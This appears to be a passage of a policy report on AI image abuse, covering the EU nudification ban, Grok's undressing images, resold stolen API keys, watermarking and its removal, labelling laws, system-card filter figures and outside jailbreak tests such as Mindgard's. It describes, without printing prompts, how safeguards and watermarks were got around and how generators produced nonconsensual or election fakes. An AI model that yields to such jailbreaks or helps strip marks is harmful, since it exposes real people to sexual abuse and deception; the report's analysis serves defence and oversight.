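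The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. Almost a year after the surge, neither regulator has decided whether X broke the law, which supports this argument.

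### What the EU nudification ban requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. The EU's member states and the European Parliament both added it in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

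Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the rule if making such material is the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose image editor can also break it, but only if two things are true:

- The system's design or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that it sees or learns about from reports.

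An organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system in order to make such material. The ban on manipulating images of adults does not cover edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

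Charging users would probably not satisfy this test on its own. It would have made abusive pictures from Grok less common, but subscribers could still have produced them with a simple request. The law requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output and a way to correct failures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The requirement to correct failures should also make it harder for a provider to ignore victims' reports, as several victims of Grok's misuse said X had done.

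It is less clear how the ban applies to pictures like those from January. The ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, but many of the images researchers counted showed people in swimwear or underwear. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

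Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers has barely begun. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the ban's first day, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. Pressure on these platforms could matter more than fines for small foreign operators that depend on app stores and advertising to find customers.

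### Stolen and resold accounts

Payment and identity rules can fail when someone other than the account holder uses the account. In a lawsuit it made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused an international group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen API keys belonging to paying customers of its AI services. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who has it can send requests that the provider attributes and bills to the customer.

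According to Microsoft, members of the group got around the safeguards and resold the access, along with instructions for making harmful pictures. Their customers used the access to create sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

A stricter identity check on new customers would not have stopped this misuse. The victims of the theft were legitimate customers who could have passed any check, and the identity records would have led investigators to them instead of the thieves. Microsoft used a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and its lawyers pursued the people behind it, which takes far more time and money than closing an account.

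Illicit resale has remained common. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The warning concerned cyberattacks and did not mention abusive images, but a resold account can be used for either, and the buyer doesn't have to show the provider any documents.

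Strict identity rules may make stolen accounts more valuable, since people who can't pass a check have more reason to buy a stolen account. A provider can reduce the damage by letting customers restrict each key to the functions it needs. A translation company's key would then be useless for editing photographs. Monitoring accounts for sudden changes in the kind of requests they make can also help.

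### Tiered access and its costs

Providers can apply different checks to different customers. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three levels of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. People could use simple educational systems anonymously. More capable systems for research and business would require registration, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and the provider would record what they did.

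The proposal assigns a system to a level by looking at its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its stated purpose and safety record. The strictest of the four results applies:

level = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Toh and Jain want independent public bodies to define the levels, because a developer that sets its own has no outside check. They also want special access for auditors and safety testers, which would help researchers who are held back by ordinary rate limits.

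This scheme fits cyberattacks and biological weapons better than abusive images. Grok did not need to be powerful or autonomous to undress people in photos. An image editor could score low on most of the scales and still do great harm, so a VLM provider would do better to set access levels by function. It might let anyone ask questions about a chart, require an account with a good record for edits to photos of real people, and give vetted doctors or content moderators a version that wrongly refuses fewer of their requests.

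Vetting has its own weaknesses. Staff have to examine applications, and a large hospital can prove its purpose more easily than a freelance journalist. Fraudsters also apply, as Anthropic found with its educational accounts and security research programmes.

Checking every user's identity would intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong. In the Delft study, the 839 users with confirmed cases were 4.2% of the roughly 20,000 who had asked Grok for images, so X would have had to check about 23 other people for each of them. Some of those people would have no accepted document, and others would have good reason to stay anonymous. A woman who wants to ask about a photo of her injuries may fear that a violent partner will find the record, and a dissident may fear that the government will demand it. Identity documents are also valuable to thieves, and a leak would harm customers long after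 they stopped using the product.

Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show that the person in the photo agreed to the edit. Fontana and colleagues could not determine consent even after reading the conversations. A provider could allow some edits only when the uploaded face matches the verified customer's, but it would then have to process biometric data and would block many harmless edits of friends and family.

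A more proportionate rule would ban users immediately for the worst abuse, but for less serious abuse would require an identity check only after a reviewer had confirmed a first case. In the Delft sample, this rule would have affected 839 people instead of about 20,000, and it could have prevented at most the same 45% of cases as an immediate ban. It would not stop each user's first abusive picture, so the provider would need filters for that.

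## What can watermarks do once a jailbreak has worked?

After a jailbreak, a watermark can show that the forbidden picture came from a particular provider, help platforms find copies, and perhaps link the picture to an account. It cannot prevent the jailbreak, because the provider adds it after the model has made the picture.

A fake news photograph loses much of its power once people learn from a watermark that AI made it, but a fake nude can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. A watermark also adds little when the source is obvious, as it was for the pictures that Grok posted on X from its own account.

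### Visible marks, signed records and hidden signals

The simplest watermark is a logo or line of text the provider adds to the finished picture. People can see it without special software, but they can also crop it out. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who describe Google DeepMind's hidden watermark in *SynthID-Image*, consider visible watermarks ineffective because software can now erase them automatically.

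Two of the largest providers have also made visible marks optional. Google has let users remove them from its AI content since August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). OpenAI tells users to ask for a visible mark if they want one, but someone making an abusive picture is unlikely to ask.

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the file. Under the C2PA standard, it works roughly as follows:

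1. The tool that makes the picture writes a record, which can include the tool's name and the time.
2. The tool adds a hash (digital fingerprint) of the picture to the record.
3. The provider signs the record with a secret key.
4. Software that later opens the file checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record may hold a picture's whole history. Forging a provider's signature would require its secret key, but the record is much easier to lose because it is stored alongside the picture instead of in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it.

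A pixel watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. After an image generator has finished, the encoder makes tiny changes across the picture, and the detector later looks for them. In simplified form, the training looks for the encoder and detector that minimise

average of [loss(marked picture, "marked") + loss(plain picture, "unmarked")]

while keeping d(original, marked) ≤ ε

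The loss is high when the detector gives the wrong answer. The function d measures how different the two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. During training, the developers also randomly crop, compress or otherwise alter the pictures so that the detector learns to find the signal after ordinary edits.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one mark for all its image generators and offer it to other companies. The encoder also adapts the pattern to each picture, which makes it harder to copy the mark from one picture to another.

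OpenAI uses both metadata and SynthID watermarks, since a watermark may survive a screenshot and metadata can hold more detail. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) finds that hidden watermarks survive normal editing well enough to expose conflicts with a file's metadata. A platform that checks only one of them could miss such a conflict.

### How a detector decides

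A SynthID detector gives each picture a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the picture counts as marked. A lower threshold misses fewer marked pictures but wrongly flags more unmarked ones.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparing each new picture with n pictures that they know to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

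Suppose n is 9,999 and five unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 6/10,000, or 0.06%. A provider that accepts false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures would report a watermark. The researchers run a similar test against pictures known to be marked, and the detector can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

False alarms add up when most images don't come from the provider, as they do for a filter when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose 1% of a million images come from the provider, and the detector finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

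| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images from the provider | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 other images | 990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,490 alarms, 9,500 are correct, or about 91%. Raising the detection rate to 99.7% would leave that share at about 91%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 99%. If only 0.1% of the images came from the provider, fewer than half of the alarms would be correct.

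A correct alarm also doesn't indicate whether the picture is harmful. Most of the 9,500 would be holiday cards, diagrams and other ordinary pictures. A platform looking for abuse would still need a filter or a victim's report to decide which marked pictures to examine.

### How well do marks survive ordinary edits?

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, compression, colour changes and added text. They compared it with several published methods, including Meta's Watermark Anything and the older StegaStamp. The table gives the share of marked pictures each detector found, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

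| Edits | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | about 72% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.4% | about 67% |
| Rotations, crops and similar, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.0% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.1% | 56.0% | about 27% |

The results suggest that a good pixel watermark can survive the changes pictures normally undergo online. The comparison probably favours SynthID, though, because Google chose the edits and had spent years preparing its system for such changes. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no published accuracy rates for Google's public detector.

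A stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to see. Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for visible flaws and collected 10,000 ratings for each method, half for marked pictures and half for unmarked ones. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp the most. Plain logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures are especially difficult to mark because they have little detail to hide a signal in. The researchers say a provider may choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so even if a provider uses SynthID, some of its images may carry no watermark.

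### Can a determined user remove the mark?

A watermark that survives ordinary edits can still fail against a deliberate attack. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, and a 2024 competition in which the winning system removed several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives an exact level of alteration beyond which no watermarking scheme of the type it studies can remain robust. Earlier work had shown that a persistent attacker eventually defeats a watermark, but did not establish how much alteration this takes.

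These results don't show how easily people can remove SynthID in practice. Many of the published attacks targeted open-source marks, which an attacker can study in full. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks on their closed system too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

Someone who has worked hard to jailbreak a model may also work to remove the watermark, while a teenager who copied a prompt may not know it exists. If half of the people making abusive pictures removed the watermark, even a perfect detector would miss their pictures. Tests of whether watermarks survive ordinary edits therefore overstate how many pictures from jailbroken models a platform would catch.

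Attackers can also use a public detector to check whether their attacks on the watermark have worked. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting detector queries as one defence. Google limits daily use of its public detector and bans automated bulk checks.

A provider can also store a fingerprint of each picture it makes and later check other pictures against the stored fingerprints. This could identify a copy after the watermark is gone, but false matches become more common as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by trusting a watermark only when the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. That would protect against forged watermarks, which could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

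### Why text is harder to mark

A 512-by-512-pixel picture contains more than 786,000 colour values, and small changes to most of them are invisible. A VLM's written answer may contain only a few hundred words, and changing many of them would change the meaning.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google's method for text:

1. The model lists possible next words and how likely each one is.
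2. Normally, a random number settles the choice between words that would fit equally well.
3. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number instead.
4. A detector with the same key checks whether the choices match the key more often than chance would explain.

The watermark's pattern is easier to detect in longer passages, where the model has made more free choices. The model has fewer such choices when it writes facts, sums or computer code. The same is probably true of dangerous technical instructions, since changing a quantity or the name of a substance would make them wrong.

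OpenAI's text watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. If 1% of a million unedited passages came from OpenAI, the detector would correctly flag about 8,000 and falsely flag about 9,900 others. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

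Watermarks offer very little protection when a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, because copying the instructions out by hand removes any metadata and rewording them also removes the pattern in the word choice.

Text watermarks can also make a person's own work look AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic says light proofreading usually changes too few words for a detector to find the mark, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

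### Who marks output, and who checks it?

The marking of AI-generated content spread quickly in 2026. Information Age reports that Google already marks most of its AI text, images, audio and video. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models released before and after the EU's rules took effect in August. Meta attaches C2PA metadata to synthetic media, according to InfoQ (2026).

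| Provider | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, plus a visible mark that users can remove | SynthID |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA, with a visible mark on request | Optional for API customers; in October, OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks |
| Anthropic | C2PA in supported image files | Watermark worldwide |
| Meta | C2PA | Has agreed to the EU's marking code |

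Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in early October 2026, so anyone who signs in can now check a file for the watermark. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean technology company. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it will soon cover Apple's models too. Google also builds checks into its Chrome browser and the Gemini app.

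People make about 1 million of these checks a day, according to Google. OpenAI's users alone create 4 billion images a week, or about 570 million a day. Even if every check were of a different OpenAI image, people would check fewer than one in 500. Marks can therefore help find copies at scale only if platforms read them automatically.

Platforms have a poor record on this. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven.

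OpenAI has offered other companies automated access to its checking tool since July 2026, which should make this easier. A platform would still have to run a detector on every upload, most of which have no mark. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, so platforms may have to do most of the computing, rather than the company whose model made the picture.

### Labelling laws

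Providers in the EU, California and China now have legal duties to mark AI content.

| Law | Start date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market before August | Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video, audio and text |
| California AI Transparency Act, providers | 2 August 2026 | Large providers must hide a disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and supply a free detection tool |
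| California AI Transparency Act, platforms | 1 January 2027 | Large platforms must look for provenance data and show users what they find |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Providers must add visible labels and metadata; platforms must check the metadata |

The 2026 amendment that banned nudification systems also set the EU's later date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the extra four months applied only to generative systems already on the market. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes that the delay did not cover other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the nudification ban.

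The European Commission published a voluntary code in June 2026 to help companies comply. It has separate sections for providers and for deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes a deepfake has to label it for viewers even if the provider has already hidden a mark in the file, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 50 therefore doesn't require a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate to label it, and the provider's hidden mark may be the only one the picture has.

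A 2025 amendment moved the start date of California's law from 1 January to August 2026. The law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. China's rules go furthest in requiring platforms to help with labelling. A platform that finds AI metadata in an upload must label it as AI content, and one that finds only other signs of AI generation must label it as suspected AI content. Chinese providers may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

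### Do labels help viewers, victims or the police?

An AI label may make people doubt true content as well as false content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". The study used text, so the effect on a realistic photograph could differ.

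Unmarked pictures create the opposite problem if people assume they are real. If 200,000 of the million images in the earlier example came from AI tools that don't use this watermark, including open-weight models that leave marks out, the detector would report no mark for about 989,500 images. About 200,300 of those, or one in five, would be AI-generated.

Google's detector page says the tool is "not a general AI detector", and OpenAI's tool reaches no conclusion when it finds no mark. A platform that labelled an image "real photo" because no mark was found would undo the benefit of these warnings.

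A detected watermark could support a victim's statement that an intimate picture is fake and show her which company to contact. The company could then look for the account that generated it and preserve the account's records for the police. Anthropic lets law enforcement, fact-checkers and researchers apply to use its text detector. These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an example of a mark that helped a victim or identified an offender.

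### Marks that identify an account

A pixel watermark can carry more than a yes or no, such as an account number. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits (zeros and ones). About 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different account number, so a provider could include four copies of the number to guard against damage.

It would need such protection. After edits of random strength, SynthID-O's detector read 99.59% of the bits correctly on average. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only about 57% of the time. A single wrong bit could turn one person's account number into another's, which is much worse than a false alarm about whether AI made a picture.

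Anthropic says nobody can trace its text watermark to a person, an organisation or a conversation. OpenAI says its public checking tool does not identify who made a picture, which leaves open whether the company could find out from its own records. Gowal and colleagues discuss watermark messages that distinguish between models, users and partner companies.

Putting an account number in every picture would expose many harmless users. Anyone who could read the number could connect all the pictures one person had made, including political satire posted under different names. A government could also demand the name of someone who made a cartoon, just as easily as it could for a fake nude.

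A provider could instead give each picture a random number and keep a private list linking each number to an account. Outsiders would learn nothing about the user from the mark, and the police would have to ask the provider for the name, ideally with a court order. California's law is similar in that it requires the hidden disclosure to include a unique identifier but bars the public detection tool from revealing personal information.

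This arrangement works only while the provider keeps the list. OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse logs for 30 days. If it kept the list for the same period, a victim who discovered a picture after two months would be too late. Keeping the list longer would help her but would also create a lasting record of what every customer had made. Even a perfect record would identify the wrong person if the offender had used a stolen account.

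## What should providers disclose, and does disclosure change anything?

Bad publicity can push a provider to fix the weakness that outsiders found. It is much less clear whether it makes the rest of the product safer. A private report can get a weakness fixed faster if the company is ready to act, especially before a release.

Safety disclosure takes four main forms:

| Disclosure | Who uses it | How it could reduce misuse |
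|---|---|---|
| System card, a document about a new model's tests and safeguards | Business customers, researchers, journalists | Customers can avoid a weak product or add their own filters, and the company has a reason to fix faults before it publishes |
| Regular report on misuse and enforcement | Regulators, other platforms, researchers | Other companies can look for the same offenders and methods |
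| Notice of a serious incident | Regulators, police, sometimes victims | Authorities can warn others and check that the company responds |
| Channel for outsiders to report weaknesses | The provider's own safety staff | The provider can act before more people find the weakness |

A misuse report can directly help people outside the company. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that OpenAI published in October 2026, about Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 false stories in news outlets. Editors who read OpenAI's report could check their own contributors. That operation relied on written articles, but a report on faked photographs could help photo editors in the same way.

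Incident notices suit rare events, but forbidden pictures probably appear every day on a service that makes billions of images a week. A regulator would learn more from a regular count than from thousands of separate notices. Public lists of incidents can't supply that count. The OECD's monitor, for example, draws on news articles, so it leaves out whatever the press doesn't report. One entry, *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), describes how researchers at Johns Hopkins University got past the filters of two image generators.

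### What do OpenAI's system cards show about images?

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, gives unusually detailed figures for the image generator. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and ran them in two modes, including a thinking mode that reasons about the request first. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then checked which forbidden pictures its filters would have caught.

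| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden images caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden images caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden images caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

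The last row is almost the same for both modes, but for different reasons. In thinking mode, the model turns many hostile requests into harmless pictures, so fewer forbidden pictures reach the filters. However, the filters miss one in eight of those, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. The forbidden pictures made in thinking mode may be harder to recognise. If they aren't, someone who got around the model's own training in thinking mode would also have a better chance of getting past the filters than in standard mode.

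The figures also help answer whether a second filter is worth having. In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 forbidden pictures and the prompt filter missed 156. If the two filters' errors were unrelated, the number that both missed would be about

87 × 156 / 685 ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. So on these prompts the filters mostly failed on different pictures, as a provider would want from two layers. An attacker who searched for prompts that fool both filters could do much better.

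OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess images such as infographics on dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological risk policy for images and applied it to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

OpenAI published less about the next version. Its September card for Images 2.5 gives percentages for each subject but not the number of prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, one of which led to a forbidden picture that the main version would have shown to the user. Even if those prompts were a fair sample of attacks, the true failure rate could be almost 3%. The extremism percentages are consistent with 39 prompts and no failures, but a product that let through 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures in a test that small.

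The company states that none of the differences in how often Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 showed forbidden pictures was statistically significant. The main version of Images 2.5 did worst on help with wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts led to a forbidden picture, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0.

The September card also lists the older product's overall failure rate as 1.64%, although the April figures were 0.9% and 0.8%. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts or the grading. Because the figure for one product roughly doubled between two cards from the same company, customers can't use system cards to rank OpenAI against Google, Anthropic or xAI unless all four run the same test.

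OpenAI uses a different test for models that answer questions about images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers its main model from September.

| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image test set | Prompts meant to produce forbidden images | Same kind, number not given | Forbidden requests that combine text and images |
| Attempts allowed | One per prompt in standard mode; repeats averaged in thinking mode | Not stated | Not stated for images |
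| Result | 0.9% and 0.8% forbidden and missed | 1.1% and 1.4% for the two versions | Generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Wrong refusals | Not given | Not given | Fewer than in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with no separate result for images |
| Outside testers | None named | None named | Outside jailbreak testing; the company Gray Swan tested prompt injection |

OpenAI first used Astra's image test for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product. The company does not describe any attack tactics in the test, so the test appears to measure whether Astra complies with a forbidden request more than whether a jailbreak works. Astra's jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cyberattacks, and OpenAI's description of them does not mention images.

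One of these jailbreak tests would be very useful for images. Automated attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI then calculates

defence rate at n attempts = share of cases in which none of n attacks gets harmful help

A rate-limit designer needs this curve because it shows how quickly protection falls as attempts rise. OpenAI could have published a similar curve for images, since it ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode. But it reported only the average per image, so readers can't tell how many prompts eventually succeeded.

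OpenAI ran the Astra jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the finished product. Such tests help compare models, but customers also need results for the complete product. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI warned that its prompt injection tests overstate robustness because it can only test attacks it knows about. Tests that use a fixed set of jailbreaks have the same limitation.

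### What would a useful report contain?

A customer or regulator could learn a great deal about image misuse from two or three pages if the provider included the following:

- The number of test prompts on each subject, how the provider wrote them, and how many needed both the image and the text to be understood
- Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with plain requests and jailbreaks counted separately
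- Results for the model alone, for each filter and for the complete product
- The share of harmless requests that the product refuses, including ones that closely resemble forbidden requests
- The previous version's results on the same test
- The names of outside testers, how long they had, what access they got and whether the company could stop them publishing
- Bans broken down by reason, and the number of days between an outside report and a fix

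The last item would take little effort to publish, and companies would find it hard to make it look better than it is. It would also show whether a company reads the reports it receives.

Outsiders would still have to trust the provider's figures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone can't solve this, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, and a company can soften or withhold a bad result. They propose audits in which independent experts see non-public information, check the company's claims and publish a conclusion.

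Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. The researchers recommend the first level, already the best current practice, for advanced AI companies in general. They think leading companies should soon reach the second, where auditors have more access and rely less on company statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

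An auditor could, for example, draw a fresh random sample of image requests and check how many forbidden pictures got through. The company couldn't prepare for that sample as it can for a published test set. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its product, and OpenAI has released several image models this year. A yearly audit would therefore need automated checks between visits. An auditor may also be lenient with a company that pays it. Several members of the Brundage group work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in audits being adopted.

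### Did publicity improve election safeguards?

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026. It asked for pictures that would support false claims about elections, and every generator produced some. The results appeared in August (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, researchers ran the prompts again.

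*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI showed real improvement. In the spring, ChatGPT sometimes produced realistic fakes, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI had also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version refused to make a fake government memo without a mark showing it was fictional, while the fast one removed the mark on request. By October, the slower version refused outright and the fast one drew a cartoon.

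Two generators got worse, and the others changed little. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures and no longer added a visible watermark, although it kept the invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

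All six had the same publicity, so publicity alone can't have been enough. It may still have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI also released Images 2.5 on 8 September, between the two rounds, and might have changed its treatment of elections anyway with the midterms approaching. OpenAI's own political test provides little evidence of a general improvement. The share of prompts that led to a forbidden picture fell from 1.06% to 0.35%, which appears to be a drop from three failures to one in a set of this size.

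A second outside test suggests the improvement is even narrower. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), from late October, reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's published examples concern ballots, memos and voting rules, and OpenAI may have protected those subjects without protecting candidates. The two groups may also have tested different versions of a product that changes often. NewsGuard sells safety services to AI companies, which gives it a reason to publicise failures, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

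Election fakes had attracted publicity long before this. In March 2024, CCDH (2024) asked several image generators for misleading pictures of candidates and voting. It tried a plain request first and then a jailbreak, and counted success with either as a safety failure. Midjourney had the worst result, producing election disinformation in 65% of cases, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Two years later, every generator in the Brennan Center's first round failed on at least one prompt.

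Some of the failures in 2026 were policy failures. Ahmed reports that Grok told the testers its rules did not list election disinformation as a forbidden activity. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but if Grok's was accurate, there was no safeguard to break, and publicity about broken safeguards would not address the problem. Ahmed also found that some models left out the incriminating detail without saying so, instead of refusing, and that another company's product could add it back.

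### What happened after Mindgard's reports?

The British security firm Mindgard got sexual and violent images from ChatGPT with a simple prompt. It told OpenAI about the weakness in May 2026 and received only an automated reply, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The researchers think OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but they found the block easy to get around.

OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it in June. It said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said that small changes still produced worrying pictures. Mindgard had also reported an earlier way of making fake nudes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but Mindgard then showed the BBC a new picture it had made another way.

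The prompt also worked on Grok in July. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, did not respond to Axios.

OpenAI evidently paid more attention to a journalist's phone call than to the researchers' own report, so publicity seems to have made it act sooner. But the company fixed one prompt at a time, and the underlying weakness remained. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from the coverage, but the BBC saw some of the pictures, and OpenAI did not dispute that its product had made them.

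Three months later, gen-ai.news reported on White Circle's method for getting nudes from newer OpenAI and Google models. No published evidence connects that method with Mindgard's, but OpenAI's changes in June had clearly not blocked all attacks of this kind.

### Private reports before release

OpenAI responded very differently when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

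| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivered its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published its findings |

SecureBio tested one early version of OpenAI's model with the separate biological filters disabled and found that it rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests all along, so users would probably have been protected without the change, but with one less layer of safeguards.

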